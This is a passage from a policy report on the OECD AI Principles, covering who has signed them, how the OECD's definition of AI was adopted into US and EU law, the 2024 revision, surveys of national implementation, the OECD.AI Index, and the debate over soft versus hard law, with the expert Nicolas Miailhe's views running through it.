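His other remarks to Mac Donald were about AI governance in general, which he described as "moving from principles to practice". He saw two obstacles. Regulators did not understand the technology well, and even the designers of GPT-4 could not explain exactly how it worked. AI was also changing faster than institutions could. He said authorities still could not properly enforce the EU's data protection law, which had applied since 2018, partly because they had too few investigators, and he expected AI to be harder to govern.

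Miailhe liked regulatory sandboxes, the controlled tests that the OECD text also encourages, but he worried that industry could capture them or governments could use them to keep foreign products out. He thought bureaucracies innovated badly and companies chased short-term profit, so he wanted philanthropy to pay for some of the work on sandboxes and audits. He was running a nonprofit at the time and could have gained from such funding.

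By 2026 Miailhe sounded more alarmed. AI Safety Connect, which he co-founded, held a panel in New Delhi on 20 February, and Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026) contains the transcript. The OECD's Secretary-General, Mathias Cormann, presented the principles there as the first globally recognised baseline for trustworthy AI. Miailhe, who opened and closed the session, said that safety was not keeping pace with the technology and that the gap in international coordination was real, urgent and "closable", but he did not assess the principles.

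Four months later Hammond-Errey (2026), in *Velocity Shock*, asked Miailhe about the safety frameworks that leading AI companies publish. He called them "useful but insufficient" and wanted outside evaluators and regulators to review them. He described government AI safety institutes as weak and underfunded. PRISM Eval could gain from more outside testing, though many people with nothing to gain from it make the same argument.

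### Signatures

Forty-two governments signed up to the principles in May 2019, and the total had reached 46 by July 2021, according to the OECD's summary of a ministerial event (2022). In New Delhi, Cormann put the number at 50. An increase of eight governments in almost seven years is slow, though every OECD member had signed on the first day, so growth has had to come from outside the organisation.

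The G20 gave the principles a much wider reach, since its members include China, India and Russia, none of which had signed the OECD text. Informa Connect's *OECD Recommendation and G20 Ministerial Statement on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) describes how G20 trade and digital economy ministers endorsed the principles on 9 June 2019, less than three weeks after the OECD vote. The ministers supported the five principles for AI actors but were more cautious about what governments should do, and only took note of the five recommendations on national policy and international co-operation.

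Signing the principles commits a country to try to carry them out, but it is poor evidence that the country can. Costa Rica signed in 2019. Six years later, its representative Marlon Avalos told a forum that his country had started a project to develop a practical toolkit for carrying out the principles, according to Digital Watch's *Open Forum #58 Collaborating for Trustworthy AI* (2025). The toolkit was meant mainly for countries in the Global South, which needed policies suited to local conditions.

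The OECD launched its AI Policy Toolkit in June 2026, after interviews and workshops in Southeast Asia, Latin America and Africa. Governments can use it to choose priorities and search for examples of what others have done, as Digital Watch's *OECD launches AI Policy Toolkit for governments* explains. The toolkit addresses roughly the capacity problem Miailhe described in 2023, though he was talking about regulators everywhere.

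### The definition in later laws

The definition of an AI system is the part of the Recommendation most widely adopted in law. In *Jerry Sheehan's speech at AI Standards Hub Global Summit*, the OECD's director for science, technology and innovation traced its spread to the US National AI Initiative Act, the EU AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention on AI. His position gave him reason to stress the success, but anyone can check the claim by comparing the texts.

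The US act adopted the 2019 wording almost unchanged. The two European texts follow the OECD's November 2023 version. By then, the 2019 definition's list of outputs did not fit programs that write text or make pictures well. The definition also assumed that humans define a system's objectives, but a system can learn unwritten objectives from its training data.

| Feature | OECD, 2019 | OECD, 2023 | EU AI Act | Council of Europe convention |
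|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objectives | Defined by humans | Explicit or implicit | Explicit or implicit | Explicit or implicit |
| Outputs | Predictions, recommendations, decisions | Content added | Same as OECD, 2023 | Same as OECD, 2023 |
| How outputs arise | Not specified | System infers them from its input | Same as OECD, 2023 | Same as OECD, 2023 |
| Change after deployment | Not mentioned | Systems vary in adaptiveness | System may be adaptive | Systems vary in adaptiveness |

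The OECD and the EU probably influenced each other. The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, from April 2021, listed "content" among the outputs of AI more than two years before the OECD did. The OECD then finished its revision a month before EU negotiators reached a deal on the Act, which made it easy for them to use the new text.

Similar definitions can also cover different systems. The EU explains in the Act's recitals that the definition excludes systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people. AIGO's definition had covered such systems. A product could therefore count as AI for the OECD but fall outside the Act.

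Still, the spread of the definition is the best evidence that the Recommendation has affected binding law, because the laws visibly reuse its wording. Lawmakers borrowed a way to decide which systems a law applies to. The EU's bans, duties for high-risk systems and fines have no counterpart in the OECD text. The spread of the definition also does not disprove Miailhe's 2023 complaint, since officials and companies can agree on the wording and still disagree about which products fit it.

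### The 2024 revision

The OECD prepared the required five-year report for its Council in 2024. It covered how governments had implemented the principles, how widely they had spread them and whether the principles were still relevant, along with adherents' views on the main opportunities and risks of advanced AI. The OECD concluded that the principles remained relevant and were a useful reference for national policy, but that some provisions needed updating, especially because of generative AI.

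In May 2024 governments kept the ten-part structure and changed a good deal inside it:

- People should be able to override, repair or safely shut down a system that risks causing undue harm or behaves in an undesired way.
- AI actors should deal with misinformation and disinformation that AI amplifies, while respecting freedom of expression.
- Safeguards should cover uses that the developer did not intend, whether or not the misuse is deliberate.
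- Information about a system should include its capabilities and limitations and, where feasible, the sources of its data.
- Companies should work with their suppliers and users to manage risks.
- Environmental sustainability is now an explicit aim.
- Governments should make their rules on AI work together across borders.

They also moved traceability and risk management from the safety principle to the accountability principle. Under that same principle, those who answer for a system are now expected to keep records and manage its risks.

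The new version of the lifecycle also breaks up AIGO's broad first phase, so that all the phases are on one level. It adds the adaptation of an existing model to a specific task, which suits a market where many companies build products on models that others have trained. Retiring a system is now a separate phase.

The clause on overriding and shutting down systems relates to Miailhe's concern about losing control of advanced AI. He told Hammond-Errey that the world should have discussed this risk much earlier. Many others shared that concern by 2024, and no known document connects him with the clause. The revised text remains non-binding and gives no regulator new powers, so it does not meet his demand for enforcement.

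### What governments have reported

The OECD has published two broad surveys of national policy. In the first, from 2021, Galindo-Romero and colleagues examined only the five recommendations to governments. They found that Canada, Finland and Japan had produced national AI strategies in 2017, others had followed over the next few years, and some were still consulting the public.

A government's strategy may match the principles without having been influenced by them. Three governments had strategies two years before the OECD Recommendation existed, and several more published theirs while AIGO was still at work or soon afterwards. The OECD also drew on its members' existing policies when it wrote the principles, so some resemblance was there from the start.

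The second survey, *The State of Implementation of the OECD AI Principles Four Years On*, came out in 2023 and gave examples for all ten principles. The OECD looked at strategies, the bodies that oversee them, and how countries regulate AI, from ethics frameworks to sandboxes and specific laws. By May 2023 its database held more than 930 policy initiatives from 71 jurisdictions, well above the number of adherents. Many governments that had never signed the Recommendation were therefore also active.

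These figures are based on what governments reported to the OECD's Observatory. A small grant programme and a national law can each count as one initiative, and a government that reports more thoroughly will appear more active. More importantly, the figures count initiatives that governments have started, so they don't measure results such as whether a hospital's software became safer or a rejected loan applicant received a useful explanation.

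Researchers outside the OECD have found a similar gap between rules and conduct. A 2026 index of 135 countries, summarised in EU-Africa Chamber's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*, found that 58 percent had some kind of framework on transparency and explainability, the best result for any topic. Implementation lagged, and governments were regulating transparency without disclosing their own use of AI. The researchers found credible evidence that governments had misused AI in 35 of the countries. The index does not test the OECD principles, since it covers many countries that never signed them, but it is a good reason not to treat a published framework as proof that a government's conduct has changed.

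### The OECD.AI Index

Counting initiatives is a crude method, and the OECD has tried to improve on it. The OECD (2026) released the OECD.AI Index on 19 February 2026, the day before Cormann spoke in New Delhi. The index combines many separate statistics into overall scores.

The Index uses 28 indicators for OECD member countries, grouped under the five recommendations to governments. According to its foreword, the technical paper goes through the usual steps for such a measure (OECD, 2026). Statisticians make data from different sources comparable and estimate missing values. They then put the indicators on a common scale, weight them, and add them up.

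The choice of weights can greatly affect a country's score. If a country scores 90 out of 100 for computing power and 30 for skills, its average is 60 when the two count equally, but 75 when computing power counts three times as much. Estimates for missing data also add uncertainty, especially where two countries have similar scores.

According to an earlier OECD page, *AI Index*, the organisation planned to base the Index on all ten principles, cover as many countries as possible and inform the 2024 review. The Index came out almost two years after the revision, covers OECD members and focuses on the five policy recommendations, leaving aside the half of the text about human rights, transparency, safety and accountability. A country could therefore score well for its research spending and computing power even if its welfare office used an unfair AI system.

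There is less evidence on how companies behave. The OECD runs a reporting scheme for the Hiroshima code of conduct, the G7's voluntary commitments for developers of advanced AI. Cormann said that 25 organisations in nine countries had submitted detailed reports on how they manage risk. The reports make companies easier to compare, but each company describes its own practices, and those with the most to hide can choose not to report.

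### Do non-binding principles delay binding law?

Critics of soft law argue that it lets everyone look responsible without having to do much. A minister can point to a signature, and a company to its ethics policy, while decisions about inspections and penalties are postponed. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, notes that almost all countries and organisations now endorse some principles. Participants in its discussions thought these would remain aspirations without tests, benchmarks and safeguards.

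Lawyers at White & Case add that the principles of the OECD, the UN and the G7 place no legal obligations on businesses. The firm thinks such texts have not made national rules more consistent in practice, though in theory they should. Much of the growth in AI governance outside the richer countries is also in soft law. In the 135-country index, 78 percent of these countries' frameworks were non-binding, compared with 42 percent in the Global North.

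Defenders answer that a flexible text is quicker to agree on and easier to change. *Shaping the Future of AI*, from the British development research programme K4D, also credits non-binding bodies with giving business and civil society a larger role. In *Bridging soft and hard law in AI governance*, the British Institute of International and Comparative Law expects soft law to shape later regulation and favours combining it with enforceable rules.

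The speed of the 2024 revision supports the principles' defenders, as does the definition of AI, which gave lawmakers in Washington, Brussels and Strasbourg a common starting point. Political interests also matter, and Ifri (2025), a French international relations institute, sees efforts to govern AI as a reflection of current geopolitical tensions. A binding text in 2019 would probably have attracted fewer signatures and taken much longer to negotiate.

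The charge of delay is hard to prove, because nobody knows what governments would have done without the principles. The EU and the United States both took part in the OECD's work, but their policies have since diverged. The EU passed a comprehensive law with fines. In the United States, federal policy shifted towards deregulation while state legislatures passed a record number of AI bills, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Signing the principles evidently neither stopped governments from legislating nor committed them to it. The critics have a stronger case when they say that the principles cannot replace law.

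Miailhe's position is close to the institute's. In 2018 he helped propose a mix of soft and hard law, and in 2023 he described a "cocktail" of self-regulation, soft rules and hard rules, with the hard rules as a backstop. He told Hammond-Errey in 2026 that standards and codes of conduct are not enough because of the incentives companies face. He said they need regulatory backstops, with enforcement strong enough to match the companies' power. As an example of competition undermining voluntary promises, he claimed that Anthropic had weakened parts of its safety policy while racing OpenAI.

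Miailhe was discussing companies' commitments and codes in general, and he did not accuse the OECD of holding back regulation. By the same reasoning, though, the principles would be useful but not sufficient on their own. For the most dangerous work, he wanted to go further than national law and supported a new institution, created by treaty, that would use cryptography to verify how the United States, China and others were using large amounts of computing power.
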